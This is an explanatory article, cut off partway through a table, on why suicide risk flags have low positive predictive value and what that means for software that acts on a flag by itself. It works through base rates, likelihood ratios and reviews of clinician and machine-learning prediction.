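# Low positive predictive value in suicide prediction and what it implies for autonomous AI intervention

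## What does positive predictive value measure in suicide prediction?

Suicide prediction means estimating how likely a person is to attempt or die by suicide within a stated period. Clinicians have long done this with interviews and questionnaires. Researchers now also build statistical models that compute a risk score from health records, and companies that run chatbots scan conversations for signs that a user is thinking about suicide. Most of these methods flag a person or conversation that falls above some cut-off.

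The positive predictive value (PPV) of a suicide prediction method is the share of flagged people who go on to have the predicted outcome. If a model flags 100 people as likely to die by suicide within a year and four of them do, its PPV is 4%. Such low values are common, mainly because suicide is rare. They have long made it hard for clinicians to decide whom to admit or follow up. They create a different problem when software can act on a flag, for instance by alerting a relative, before anyone has reviewed the case.

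### What counts as a case

Readers can interpret a PPV only if they know what the system is meant to predict or detect. The usual targets are death by suicide, suicide attempt, hospital-treated self-harm, and currently expressed suicidal thoughts.

*About Suicide Prevention*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, defines suicide as death from injuring oneself with the intent to die. A suicide attempt is self-harm with any intent to end one's life that the person survives. Self-harm is broader and includes acts with no wish to die, because the definition in *Terms used in this guideline*, from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, applies "irrespective of the apparent purpose of the act". Researchers often narrow it to self-harm that led to hospital treatment, because hospital records then supply the outcome for everyone in the study. As a result, a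 person who self-harms but never goes to hospital is counted as not having self-harmed.

Detection means recognising suicidal thoughts that someone is expressing now. The evidence is already in the conversation, so a second reader could check the flag the same day. Prediction concerns future deaths, attempts and hospital visits, and a flag can be checked only by waiting to see what happens. In *Suicide risk assessment*, Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) make the same distinction for clinicians, between describing how severe a patient's suicidal state is today and forecasting what the patient will do.

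The base rate, which is the share of a population that has the outcome within a stated time window, differs greatly between these targets. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and substance use, estimates from its 2025 survey that 5.3% of adults had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year and 0.9% attempted suicide. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, the figures were 10.3% and 2.9%. Deaths are far rarer, at about 18 per 100,000 adults a year (0.018%) in CDC's *Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors Among Adults Aged ≥18 Years*, which uses data up to 2019. For each adult who died by suicide, about three went into hospital for non-fatal suicidal behaviour, 31 reported an attempt in the past year and 234 reported seriously considering suicide.

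Published studies do not always state clearly which outcome they predict. In *Lost in Translation*, Hughes and Pitman (2026) compared how researchers use collective terms and found that "suicidal behaviour" can mean attempts only, attempts and deaths, or thoughts and attempts. The meaning of "suicidality" is no more consistent. A PPV for "suicidal behaviour" can therefore be many times the PPV for death even if the model is no better.

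### Twenty thousand discharged patients

Suppose a group of hospitals discharges 20,000 psychiatric inpatients and runs a model over their records to predict who will die by suicide within a year. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, uses 0.5% as the one-year base rate of suicide in such a population. At that rate, 100 patients will die by suicide within the year and 19,900 will not.

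Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. If the model has a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%, the review's pooled values for predicting suicide in cohort studies, it flags 45 of the 100 people who will die. It also flags 5% of the 19,900 who will not, which is 995 people.

| | Died by suicide within a year | Did not | Total |
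|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 995 | 1,040 |
| Not flagged | 55 | 18,905 | 18,960 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

The PPV is 45 divided by 1,040, or 4.3%. The model raises about 22 false alarms for every correct flag, and it fails to flag more than half of the patients who die by suicide. The flag is still informative, even though the absolute risk is small. Flagged patients die by suicide at about fifteen times the rate of unflagged ones (4.3% against 0.29%).

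Sensitivity and PPV are easy to confuse because both have the 45 correct flags as their numerator. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, distinguish them by direction in time. Sensitivity is calculated backward from the outcome, as the share of people who had it who were flagged. PPV is calculated forward from the flag, as the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. Someone deciding what to do about a flagged patient needs PPV, because the outcome has not happened yet. The overall percentage of correct classifications doesn't help with that decision either, because a model that flagged nobody would classify 99.5% of these patients correctly, compared with 94.8% for the model in the table.

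### The same result by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer and shows where it comes from. It is simplest in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × LR+

The positive likelihood ratio, LR+, is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), or how many times more likely the model is to flag a case than a non-case. In the example, it is 0.45 / 0.05 = 9. Before any flag, the odds of suicide within the year are 100 to 19,900, or 1 to 199. After a flag, they are 9 to 199, which is a probability of 9 / (9 + 199), or 4.3%. The table shows the same increase. Flagging keeps 45% of the cases and 5% of the non-cases, so the ratio of cases to non-cases rises ninefold, from 100:19,900 to 45:995.

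The model's quality affects PPV only through LR+. The only other input is the base rate, which can have a much larger effect. Spittal and colleagues calculate that an LR+ of 9 gives a one-year PPV of 0.09% for suicide in the general population (base rate 0.01%) and 63% for repeat self-harm among people discharged after hospital treatment for self-harm (base rate 16%). Teismann and colleagues quote an extreme example from the suicide researcher Craig Bryan, in which a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a PPV of 96% in a group where 20,000 in 100,000 die by suicide, but 1.3% in the US population, where about 13 in 100,000 do. Shortening the prediction window also lowers the PPV, since fewer deaths occur in a week than in a year.

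The same rule can be used to calculate the likelihood ratio needed to reach a given PPV. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, do this for a base rate of 1%. A PPV of 10% requires an LR+ of 11, a PPV of 25% requires 33, and a PPV of 50% requires 99. For the discharged patients, whose base rate is half as high, a PPV of 50% would require an LR+ of 199. Fanshawe and Fazel caution that likelihood ratios may themselves change with the base rate, so applying one population's ratio to another is an approximation.

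Changing the predicted outcome affects the PPV as much as changing the population. The 995 false alarms in the example are people who did not die by suicide within a year, but some of them will have harmed themselves or attempted suicide in that time. About 6.5% of people discharged from psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year, so if a flag with an LR+ of 9 for self-harm were available for the same kind of patients, its one-year PPV would be 38.5%. In *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?*, Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski (2023) suggest that adolescents whom a model wrongly classes as having attempted suicide may be "true alarms", people at raised risk of a later attempt. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the flagged group as healthy, but a flag for self-harm is still not a prediction of death. Fanshawe and Fazel point out that most patients with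 suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide.

### Why a model can rank well and still have a low PPV

Most models produce a score, and someone picks the cut-off. The most common summary of the score's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

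The AUROC compares one case with one non-case at a time, so it is unaffected by whether non-cases outnumber cases by two to one or by 199 to one, but the PPV depends heavily on that ratio. A model may rank people well and put 95% of non-cases below the cut-off. At 199 to one, the remaining 5% will still outnumber the cases by about ten to one.

*Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* (Barak-Corren et al., 2023) reports on a model that predicted suicidal behaviour among 7,560 patients with multiple sclerosis, with an AUROC of 0.77. Over a follow-up of more than a year, 52 of the patients had suicidal behaviour. At a cut-off with 95% specificity, the model flagged 12 of the 52 along with 375 other patients, a PPV of 3%. At a lower cut-off, with 80% specificity, it flagged 33 of the 52, but false positives rose to 1,502 and the PPV fell to 2%.

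Van Calster and colleagues argue that the AUROC properly measures ranking, even for rare outcomes, where some statisticians consider it misleading. They think the mistake is to treat it as a measure of usefulness, since there is no AUROC value above which a model becomes useful. That seems right, but it makes it important which measures studies report. *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, a systematic review of models for suicidal thoughts and behaviours, covered 104 studies, of which 84 reported the AUROC and only 46 the PPV.

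A measure of ranking such as the AUROC also leaves out calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 4 in 100 of the patients it assigns a 4% risk go on to have the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would not change the AUROC. That change wouldn't matter to someone who only wants a list in order of risk, but a system that acts whenever the predicted risk passes a fixed threshold would almost never act. Calibration also matters because the PPV is an average over everyone flagged, and the people just above the cut-off will usually have a lower risk than that average.

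### Why studies with half cases inflate PPV

A cohort study follows a whole group and counts who has the outcome, so the base rate in the data is the real one. In a case-control study, the researchers set the base rate themselves, because they pick how many people with and without the outcome to include, often in equal numbers.

If the model from the worked example is tested on the 100 patients who died by suicide and only 100 who did not, it flags 45 of the cases and 5 of the controls, so its PPV rises to 90%. Its sensitivity, specificity and LR+ stay the same. The PPV rises only because the calculation now leaves out 19,800 people who did not die by suicide.

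Two entries in the review by Spittal and colleagues show how much PPV depends on prevalence. Obeid's team (2020) tested a model for self-harm on 342 people, 50.9% of them cases, and found a PPV of 86.4% and an LR+ of 6.1. Shortreed's team (2023) predicted suicide within 90 days in a cohort sample of more than 4.5 million. The LR+ was more than twice as high, at 13.1, but the PPV was 0.3%. The outcomes differ, so the two PPVs are not directly comparable, but even for self-harm, an LR+ of 6 gives a PPV of only 8.4% at the general population's one-year base rate of 1.5%.

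The usual way to correct a study's positive predictive value is to recalculate it using the study's likelihood ratio and the base rate in the population where the model will run. This correction is only partial, because the likelihood ratio may also be too high if the study's controls were healthy people. Cases are easier to distinguish from healthy people than from other distressed patients in a clinic.

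### What can follow a flag

The PPV says how often a flag is right. How much that matters depends on what happens next, and the possible actions fall into five levels, from the least to the most intrusive:

1. Reply or show a helpline. A chatbot adds the number of a crisis line to its answer.
2. Restrict or reroute the service. The software stops a role-play and moves the conversation to a more cautious model.
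3. Notify a contact the person chose. A message goes to a sister whom the user named in the settings.
4. Notify someone the person did not choose. Monitoring software at a school emails a pupil's parents.
5. Send police or emergency services, or start compulsory care. Officers arrive at the user's home.

An intervention is autonomous if software takes an action that affects the person or informs a third party, and no human has judged the individual case beforehand. Approving the cut-off in advance for all users does not count as judging a case. An intervention's level does not determine whether it is autonomous. For example, in the feature described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, an adult user names another adult, who must accept the role. When automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that the company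 may notify this person and encourages the user to contact them directly. That message is an autonomous action at level 1. The notification, at level 3, is not autonomous, because a small team of trained people reviews the situation before it is sent.

Of the 1,040 people flagged in the worked example, 995 were not going to die by suicide that year. At level 1 they see a phone number they may not have needed, while at level 5 police come to their door. The PPV is 4.3% in both cases, but each error does far more harm at level 5. Van Calster and colleagues show that a risk cut-off implies how many unnecessary interventions are acceptable for each one that reaches a true case. Acting at a 10% risk means accepting up to nine, whereas the discharged patients' flag produces 22 false positives for each true case. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale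 clinical data*, a study of suicide risk models, reports that health systems choose cut-offs in much the same way, by weighing the intensity and cost of the intervention against the PPV among the people flagged.

There is little disagreement about the mildest and most drastic responses to a prediction. Fanshawe and Fazel think that a rise in risk from 1% to between 5% and 10% may be worth knowing about, alongside a clinical assessment, when the response is as simple as drawing up a safety plan with the patient. Teismann and colleagues think that predictions of rare events are not accurate enough to justify high-stakes decisions about individuals. A PPV cannot establish that a police visit would prevent a death. Anyone who argues that 22 unnecessary visits, or even 200, are justified because a death is so much worse has to assume that it would. The PPV does limit how often an intervention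 could save a life. If 45 of 1,040 flagged patients would otherwise die by suicide within the year, then even an intervention that never failed could avert a death in at most 4.3% of the cases where a person or an AI system carried it out.

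## How accurate are clinicians, questionnaires and machine-learning models?

The 45% sensitivity and 95% specificity in the worked example come from pooled studies of machine-learning models. Clinicians were forecasting suicide long before such models existed. According to Teismann and colleagues, researchers have warned repeatedly since the 1950s that these forecasts are too inaccurate to be useful for individual patients.

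### Clinicians and risk scales

In 1983 the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny concluded from a prospective study that no item of information, alone or combined with others, could usefully identify the particular people who will die by suicide. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* (2017) notes that each item he used had a statistically significant association with suicide. Goldstein's team later had even less success. *Pokorny's complaint* (2017) reports that the team followed 1,906 patients with mood disorders, and none of the 46 who died by suicide during the study was in the high-risk group.

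Franklin's team (2017) pooled 365 longitudinal studies and found that any single risk factor predicts suicide attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, and that prediction had not improved in fifty years. Teismann and colleagues point out that no therapist would base an assessment on one or two factors, so the finding is less damning for clinical assessment than it sounds.

*Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) examined risk categories that combine several factors, which is closer to clinical practice. Over an average follow-up of five years, 5.5% of high-risk patients died by suicide, against 0.9% of lower-risk patients. The high-risk category had an estimated sensitivity of 56% and specificity of 79%, which gives a positive likelihood ratio (LR+) of 2.7. The 5.5% works out at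 only about 1% a year, although it compares well with other figures for suicide.

Reviewers of suicide risk questionnaires have also been critical. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) quotes the conclusions of three reviews, including that the scales "are not clinically useful".

The main source on clinicians' unaided judgement is *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm* (Woodford et al., 2019), a meta-analysis of eight studies. Clinicians had classed as high risk 31% of the patients who later harmed themselves and 15% of those who did not, which gives an LR+ of only about 2. Their PPV was 22%, which is high for this field, but the outcome was self-harm in groups where self-harm is common.

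Much less is known about how well clinicians predict death. In *Risks and benefits of probabilistic suicide risk tools*, Fazel, Runeson and colleagues know of only one study of clinicians' suicide risk assessments after self-harm, by Randall's team (2019), and quote an AUROC of 0.54 over 12 months. In *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026) cite the same study for an AUROC of 0.57 for suicide death, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.73. That interval includes both accuracy worse than chance and accuracy as good as that of many models. Corke and colleagues pooled ten samples of clinical judgement and found that the odds of suicide were 4.7 times as high among patients whom clinicians rated high risk as among the rest, which suggests that clinicians do better than chance.

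Patients' own answers can be useful when combined with their records. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (2022) describes a model for emergency-department patients that used health records and 20 self-reported items. The 28.7% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 64.8% of the suicide attempts in the following month, and 30.7% of these high-scoring patients made an attempt. That PPV is remarkably high for such a short window, mainly because the base rate was high. The figures imply that about 14% of all the patients attempted suicide within the month. They also imply an LR+ of about 2.8 for the flag, hardly better than the old risk categories.

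### Reviews of statistical models before 2025

Belsher and colleagues (2019) reviewed 17 studies of 64 statistical models, with more than 14 million participants. According to HCPLive, they concluded that of every 100 people the models predicted would die by suicide, 99 would not. Seven of the models, from the US military and veterans' health systems, would have flagged between a quarter and a half of the people who died. Corke and colleagues quote the review as saying that the models' accuracy in predicting a future suicide "is near zero", which refers to their positive predictive value (PPV) rather than their positive likelihood ratio (LR+).

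Corke and colleagues examined a wider set of 102 models from 86 papers, covering 20 million people and almost 107,000 suicides. The models classified as high-risk 44% of the people who died by suicide and 16% of those who did not. In the 36 cohort studies, whose follow-up periods varied, 2.8% of the high-risk group died by suicide, so about 34 of every 35 high-risk classifications were false positives.

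Even these results probably overstate how well the models predict. All 102 were exploratory, meaning that researchers fitted each model to people whose outcomes they already knew and measured its strength on the same people. The researchers examined more than 12,000 candidate risk factors and kept only 777 across all the finished models. Corke and colleagues calculate that over 600 of the candidates could have passed the usual significance test by chance alone.

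Machine learning did better than the other methods, but the difference between methods was not statistically significant and the confidence intervals overlapped. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of suicide in the high-risk group with the odds in everyone else, was 11.6 for machine learning, 7.7 across all models and 4.7 for clinical judgement. Machine-learning models used an average of 26 risk factors and other statistical models 6.5. Among the latter, models with two or three factors did as well as those with more. Some machine-learning teams also counted clinic visits instead of people, which can inflate results if people who die by suicide attend more often.

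### The 2025 review of machine learning

Spittal and colleagues searched eight databases up to April 2025 for studies of machine-learning models that predicted suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. They excluded self-reported outcomes and studies that did not give enough data to work out how many flagged and unflagged people had the outcome. The remaining 53 studies, 30 of them from the United States, contained 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. Where a study reported several cut-offs, the reviewers used the one that flagged the top 5% of risk scores. This choice largely explains the pooled specificity of 95%, because when an outcome is rare, a model that flags 5% of everyone also flags about 5% of the people without the outcome.

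For suicide, the cohort studies gave a pooled AUROC of 0.69, a sensitivity of 45%, a specificity of 95% and an LR+ of 9.9. At a base rate of 0.7%, the PPV was 6%. For self-harm, the sensitivity was 46%, the specificity 95% and the LR+ 9.4, but the PPV was 17% because the base rate was three times as high, at 2.1%. The suicide estimates are imprecise, with credible intervals of 3.8 to 21.9 for the LR+ and 3% to 14% for the PPV.

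The case-control studies of self-harm appeared much more accurate than the cohort studies, with an AUROC of 0.93 and a sensitivity of 82%, but their LR+ of 9.2 was no higher. When the reviewers replaced the artificial share of cases with the base rate from the cohort studies, the PPV was 16%.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for choosing who gets an intensive intervention, and predict no better than the old risk scales. They would rather offer every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm an assessment of needs and effective aftercare. Their comparison with the old scales seems too harsh, because an LR+ of 9.9 is well above the 2.7 of the categories that Large and colleagues studied. Part of that gap comes from the cut-off, since a test that flags 5% of non-cases will usually have a higher LR+ than one that flags 21%, but the cut-off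 probably doesn't explain all of it.

The quality of the studies is also a concern. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, with 26 at high risk and 24 at unclear risk. Nine studies did not report the period over which they counted the outcome. Several studies used data from the same health systems, and the reviewers could not adjust for the overlap.

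### Why a PPV of 6% is generous

The 6% PPV depends on the 0.7% base rate, which is an average over twelve very different groups. In an Iranian study of people who had already attempted suicide, 8.4% died by suicide over more than a year. In the US outpatient cohorts, a few in every 10,000 visits were followed by a suicide within 90 days. Two of the twelve groups come from Danish case-cohort studies, which compare people who died by suicide with a sample of the wider population. Suicides make up about 5% of each Danish group, far above the real rate, because of how the researchers sampled. The 0.7% comes from averaging all twelve shares with equal weights on the reviewers' transformed scale. Without the two Danish studies, the average falls to about 0.3% and the PPV to about 3%.

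When a study reported several follow-up periods, the reviewers also chose the longest because, they wrote, this gives "the most optimistic positive predictive value". A service deciding whom to call this week needs to predict risk over a much shorter period.

Individual studies in the review show how much difference this makes. The worked example in the previous section had a one-year PPV of 4.3% for psychiatric inpatients after discharge. In a Danish cohort of 180,795 such patients, a model's PPV for suicide within 30 days was 0.3%. In a cohort of US veterans who were former psychiatric inpatients, the PPV within 180 days was 1.6%.

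Among US outpatients, PPVs are even lower relative to the length of the prediction window. Simon, Johnson and colleagues built one of the field's most influential models in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (2018). For visits to mental health specialists, it had an LR+ of 11 for suicide within 90 days, slightly better than the pooled figure, and a PPV of 0.3%. Shortreed's 2023 model for the same kind of visit also had a PPV of 0.3%. For a 2023 study of a similar cohort by Coley's team, the review lists a PPV of 13.9%, but also an LR+ of more than 850, about 65 times that of Shortreed's model. Because this result is so different from those of similar studies, it is a poor guide to what such models can do.

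| Basis of the prediction | Outcome and window | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR+ | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' judgement (Woodford's team) | Self-harm, various | 31% | 85% | 2.1 | 22% |
| High-risk categories (Large and colleagues) | Suicide, five years on average | 56% | 79% | 2.7 | 5.5% |
| Exploratory models (Corke and colleagues) | Suicide, various | 44% | 84% | 2.8 | 2.8% |
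| Machine learning, cohort studies (Spittal and colleagues) | Self-harm, various | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Machine learning, cohort studies (Spittal and colleagues) | Suicide, various | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Model for mental health visits (Simon and colleagues) | Suicide, 90 days | 48% | 96% | 11 | 0.3% |

The weakest flag in the table has the highest PPV and the strongest has the lowest, because the studies used different outcomes, populations and time windows. PPV therefore can't be used to rank these methods.

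### What it means that the top 5% held 48% of suicides

The model built by Simon and colleagues is better known for the share of suicide attempts and suicides that followed its highest-scoring visits. *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data* (2021) describes how the team analyzed almost 20 million visits by about 3 million patients in seven US health systems and found 24,133 suicide attempts and 1,240 suicides in the 90 days after a visit. They fitted a logistic regression to up to five years of each patient's records, with a procedure that drops predictors of little value. Among visits to mental health specialists, the 5% with the highest scores accounted for 43% of the suicide attempts and 48% of the suicides. In primary care, the top 5% accounted for 48% of the attempts and 43% of the suicides.

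A visit in the top 5% was nearly ten times as likely as the average visit to precede a suicide within 90 days. A health system that could follow up only one visit in twenty would do far better to choose these visits than to choose at random.

With a PPV of 0.3%, roughly 330 flagged visits corresponded to one suicide within 90 days, so a flag did not mean that a person was likely to die by suicide in that period. More than half of the suicides followed visits that the model had not flagged. These figures count visits, so someone who attends often can appear many times, and a single death can fall within 90 days of several visits. Simon made a modest claim for the models, telling NIMH, the US mental health research institute, that clinicians could now use them as an aid in finding high-risk patients and that health systems could use them to contact those who miss or cancel appointments.

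Similar data give a much higher PPV for suicide attempts. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) analysed 25.8 million visits. Of the visits to mental health specialists, 0.65% preceded an attempt, fatal or not, within 90 days. Of the 1% of these visits with the highest scores, 11% did. But this strict cut-off identified only 18% of the visits that preceded an attempt.

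### A review with a more favourable verdict

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reviewed similar research in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* and were more hopeful. They included conventional regression models as well as machine learning, and found 167 models and 29 external validations, which test a model on people from a place or time that its developers had not used. The median C index in those validations was 0.81 overall and 0.76 for suicide. For a yes-or-no outcome, the C index is the same as the AUROC. They consider this performance comparable to that of prediction models in cardiovascular and respiratory medicine, and think pessimism about predicting suicide lacks evidence.

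Five models stood out for ranking people well by risk and giving probabilities that roughly matched what happened. One, OxMIS, estimates the one-year risk of suicide in people with severe mental illness. The other four, by Simon and colleagues, estimate the risk of suicide attempts and suicide deaths within 90 days of a mental health or general medical visit.

The two reviews hardly differ on the overall quality of the field. Seyedsalehi and colleagues rated every development study and all but two of the external validations at high risk of bias. Researchers had externally validated only 14 of the 167 models, and had checked calibration for 15 of the 167 during development. For 41 models, the developers had artificially balanced the numbers of cases and non-cases in the data, which makes a model overestimate risk, and only one of these models was later corrected. Some models could never work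 in a clinic because their developers had used each patient's records up to the day of the first suicide attempt, a date nobody knows in advance.

Some of the shortlisted models overestimate risk for the patients they score highest. Among visits scored above the 99.5th percentile, the models for suicide death overestimated risk two- to fourfold. OxMIS also overestimated risk at the top of its range, though in one validation only 1.3% of patients had predictions that high. These errors matter little across the whole range of patients, but a program that intervenes only at very high predicted risk would be relying on the least trustworthy probabilities.

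Some researchers appear repeatedly in this dispute. Seena Fazel, the senior author of this review, helped develop OxMIS, the tool tested in both validations at low risk of bias. One of those validations was in the paper that introduced OxMIS. On the sceptical side, Matthew Large co-wrote both the 2016 and 2021 meta-analyses.

### Is PPV the wrong measure?

The 2018 model for suicide after mental health visits appears in both reviews. Spittal and colleagues evaluate it as a test and report that it misses 52% of suicides and has a PPV of 0.3%, while Seyedsalehi and colleagues list it among the five models that perform well. Both descriptions are accurate, because a model can estimate risk correctly and still have a low PPV. If it gives each of a thousand visits a 0.3% risk and three of them precede a suicide, its probabilities are right, but a warning after every visit that the patient will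 die by suicide would be wrong 997 times.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (2024), argue against judging models by PPV. A prediction model can give each person a probability instead of sorting people into high and low risk. Doctors have long used the Framingham score in this way to estimate a patient's probability of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years. A cut-off loses information because it treats people just above and just below it as different, and everyone above it as alike. PPV also changes with the cut-off, and the right cut-off depends on what action will follow. For example, a clinician might reasonably want a higher predicted risk before admitting a patient who has good support at home. On this view, researchers should establish that a model ranks people well and is well calibrated before asking whether it is useful for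 a particular decision.

A low PPV can be enough to justify some interventions. An economic analysis of US primary care estimated the PPV that a test with 95% specificity would need for the intervention it triggers to be cost-effective. For safety planning and telephone calls, the required PPV was only 0.8% for suicide attempts or 0.07% for suicide deaths. For a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, the figures were 1.7% and 0.2%. The 2018 model's PPV of 0.3% would exceed both thresholds for deaths. That comparison is rough, since patients of mental health specialists differ from those in primary care, and such an analysis has to assume that the calls or the therapy work. Even so, it casts doubt on the claim that a PPV below 1% makes a model useless for every purpose.

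Spittal and colleagues are not persuaded by this argument, because a cut-off strict enough to ration an expensive treatment excludes most future cases, many of whom could also have benefited. Their objection is strongest when everyone could receive the treatment, as they propose for patients who come to hospital after self-harm. It is weaker for a health system that cannot telephone all of its millions of outpatients.

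The two sides have more recently disagreed about OxSATS, a model from the Oxford group that estimates the risk of suicide after a hospital visit for self-harm. Cockburn and Large (2025) warned clinicians that the tool would miss more than half of suicides. Fazel and colleagues replied that its sensitivity was 82% at the main cut-off in the original validation. Sensitivity depends on the cut-off, so neither figure is enough to judge the model by. Fazel and colleagues advise against fixed cut-offs altogether and say clinicians need to be free to override the tool's estimate.

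The Oxford group is right that whether a PPV is too low depends on what the flag is used for. But they are defending a probability that a clinician weighs along with everything else known about the patient, and their defence does not carry over to software that acts alone. Such software has to turn the probability into a yes or a no for each person, and the PPV at that cut-off determines what share of its interventions are needless. Seyedsalehi and Fazel themselves accept that the PPV will be low at any cut-off for an outcome as rare as suicide.

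### New validations and the problem of calibration

Probabilities can replace categories only if they are accurate where people use them. Most researchers have tested their models on old records. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, ran a model live for 77,973 patients to predict suicide attempts within 30 days. It performed well in non-psychiatric settings, but its accuracy varied enough between settings that they recommend recalibrating and updating such models before each new deployment.

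In September 2026, Lagerberg and colleagues published the first test in England of OxSATS, a model developed from Swedish national registers. They applied it to 16,130 people who had come to a large hospital in Oxford after self-harm between 2000 and 2018. Within 12 months, 106 of them (0.7%) had died by suicide, counting deaths of undetermined intent. The model ranked these patients by risk nearly as well as it had ranked the Swedish patients, with a C index of 0.73 compared with 0.77.

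The model's probabilities were much too high. The number of deaths was only 57% of the number predicted, and the error grew with the predicted risk. Suicide after self-harm was less common in the Oxford data than in the Swedish data, and the hospital's records lacked one of the model's eleven predictors, recent psychotropic medication. After Lagerberg and colleagues refitted the model to the Oxford patients, predicted and observed deaths matched. Refitting is meant to produce that match, so it is little evidence of how the new version would perform at another hospital. Refitting also lowered everyone's predicted risk, so the original cut-offs no longer apply directly, and a service that wants to use a cut-off would have to work out its own.

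## Could better models overcome the rarity of suicide?

In principle, a high enough positive likelihood ratio (LR+) can offset a low base rate. Teismann and colleagues doubt that this will happen for suicide. They call the limit on predicting an individual's behaviour structural rather than technical, and expect little from gradual improvements in method. Whether they are right depends on how high the LR+ would have to be and whether any data source comes close.

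### How strong a flag would need to be

Spittal and colleagues calculated the PPV a hypothetical model would have over one year in different populations. Part of their table is below. The pooled machine-learning models achieved an LR+ of about 10.

| Outcome and population | One-year base rate | PPV at LR+ 10 | PPV at LR+ 20 | PPV at LR+ 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
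| Suicide, after psychiatric discharge | 0.5% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 20% |
| Suicide, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 29% | 51% |
| Repeat self-harm, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 79% | 91% |

The 17% may be too high. In the Oxford test of OxSATS, 0.7% of patients died by suicide within a year of coming to hospital after self-harm, and at that rate an LR+ of 10 gives a PPV of 6% to 7%.

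Spittal and colleagues think a PPV would be high enough for clinical use only with an LR+ of at least 50 and a base rate of at least 6.5%, or an LR+ of at least 20 and a base rate of at least 16%. At those minimums, the PPV is nearly 80%. No suicide outcome in their table meets either pair of thresholds, but 80% is a very demanding standard for an intervention as mild as a telephone call.

A PPV of 50% is a more modest target. It means odds of 1 to 1 after the flag, so the required LR+ equals the odds against the outcome beforehand:

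required LR+ = (1 − base rate) / base rate

For suicide within a year of psychiatric discharge, this gives the required LR+ of 199 already mentioned. For suicide within a week of discharge, the base rate is about 0.06%, so the required LR+ rises to about 1,670. Among 100,000 newly discharged patients, about 60 will die by suicide in that week. A model with 50% sensitivity flags 30 of them. To reach a PPV of 50%, it can flag only 30 of the other 99,940 patients, so it needs a specificity of about 99.97%. With perfect sensitivity, it would still need about 99.94%.

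Existing models fall far short of this. Apart from the implausible result from Coley's team, no cohort study of suicide in the review had an LR+ much above 13. Some models of self-harm did better. Zheng's team (2020) reached an LR+ of 62 for self-harm within a year among general hospital patients, but the model flagged only 7% of those who went on to harm themselves. Spittal and colleagues explain that a high LR+ usually requires a specificity of 97% or more, and a cut-off that strict misses most cases.

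Combining different kinds of evidence could help, because the likelihood ratios of independent signals multiply. Suppose a patient had three flags, each with 45% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and each unrelated to the others both among patients who die by suicide and among those who don't. Together the flags would multiply the odds of suicide by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729, giving a PPV of about 30% in the week after discharge. But only 9% of the patients who died by suicide would have all three flags. Real signals also overlap, since a person's diagnosis, clinical notes and questionnaire answers often reflect the same distress.

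### Why a shorter window means more false alarms

A clinician deciding whether to admit someone needs to know their risk over the next few hours or days. Teismann and colleagues estimated how a flag would perform over such periods by combining published suicide rates after psychiatric discharge with the sensitivity and specificity of the old high-risk categories. For each correct prediction, they calculate about 77 false alarms over a year, 660 over a week and 4,600 over a day. A flagged patient who dies by suicide three months later counts as a correct prediction over a year but a false alarm over a week.

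These figures come from a model, and the one-day figure is especially rough because it spreads the first week's suicide rate evenly over seven days. Teismann and colleagues also applied the same sensitivity and specificity to every window. Raising the LR+ from 2.7 to 10 would cut the false alarms to about 20 over a year and 175 over a week. A model that used short-lived signals might do even better. A past attempt remains in a person's history from week to week, so it helps identify who is at risk but does little to predict when. A change that appears only in the days before an attempt could have a much higher LR+ over a week than over a year.

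In *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models*, Yang, Mitra and colleagues (2025) trained a model on US veterans' psychiatric discharges and tested it on 126,800 later discharges. They flagged the 5% with the highest scores.

| Time after discharge | False alarms per correct prediction (Teismann and colleagues, modelled) | PPV (Yang and colleagues, measured) | False alarms per correct prediction (from the measured PPV) |
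|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4,600 | | |
| 1 week | 660 | 0.19% | 530 |
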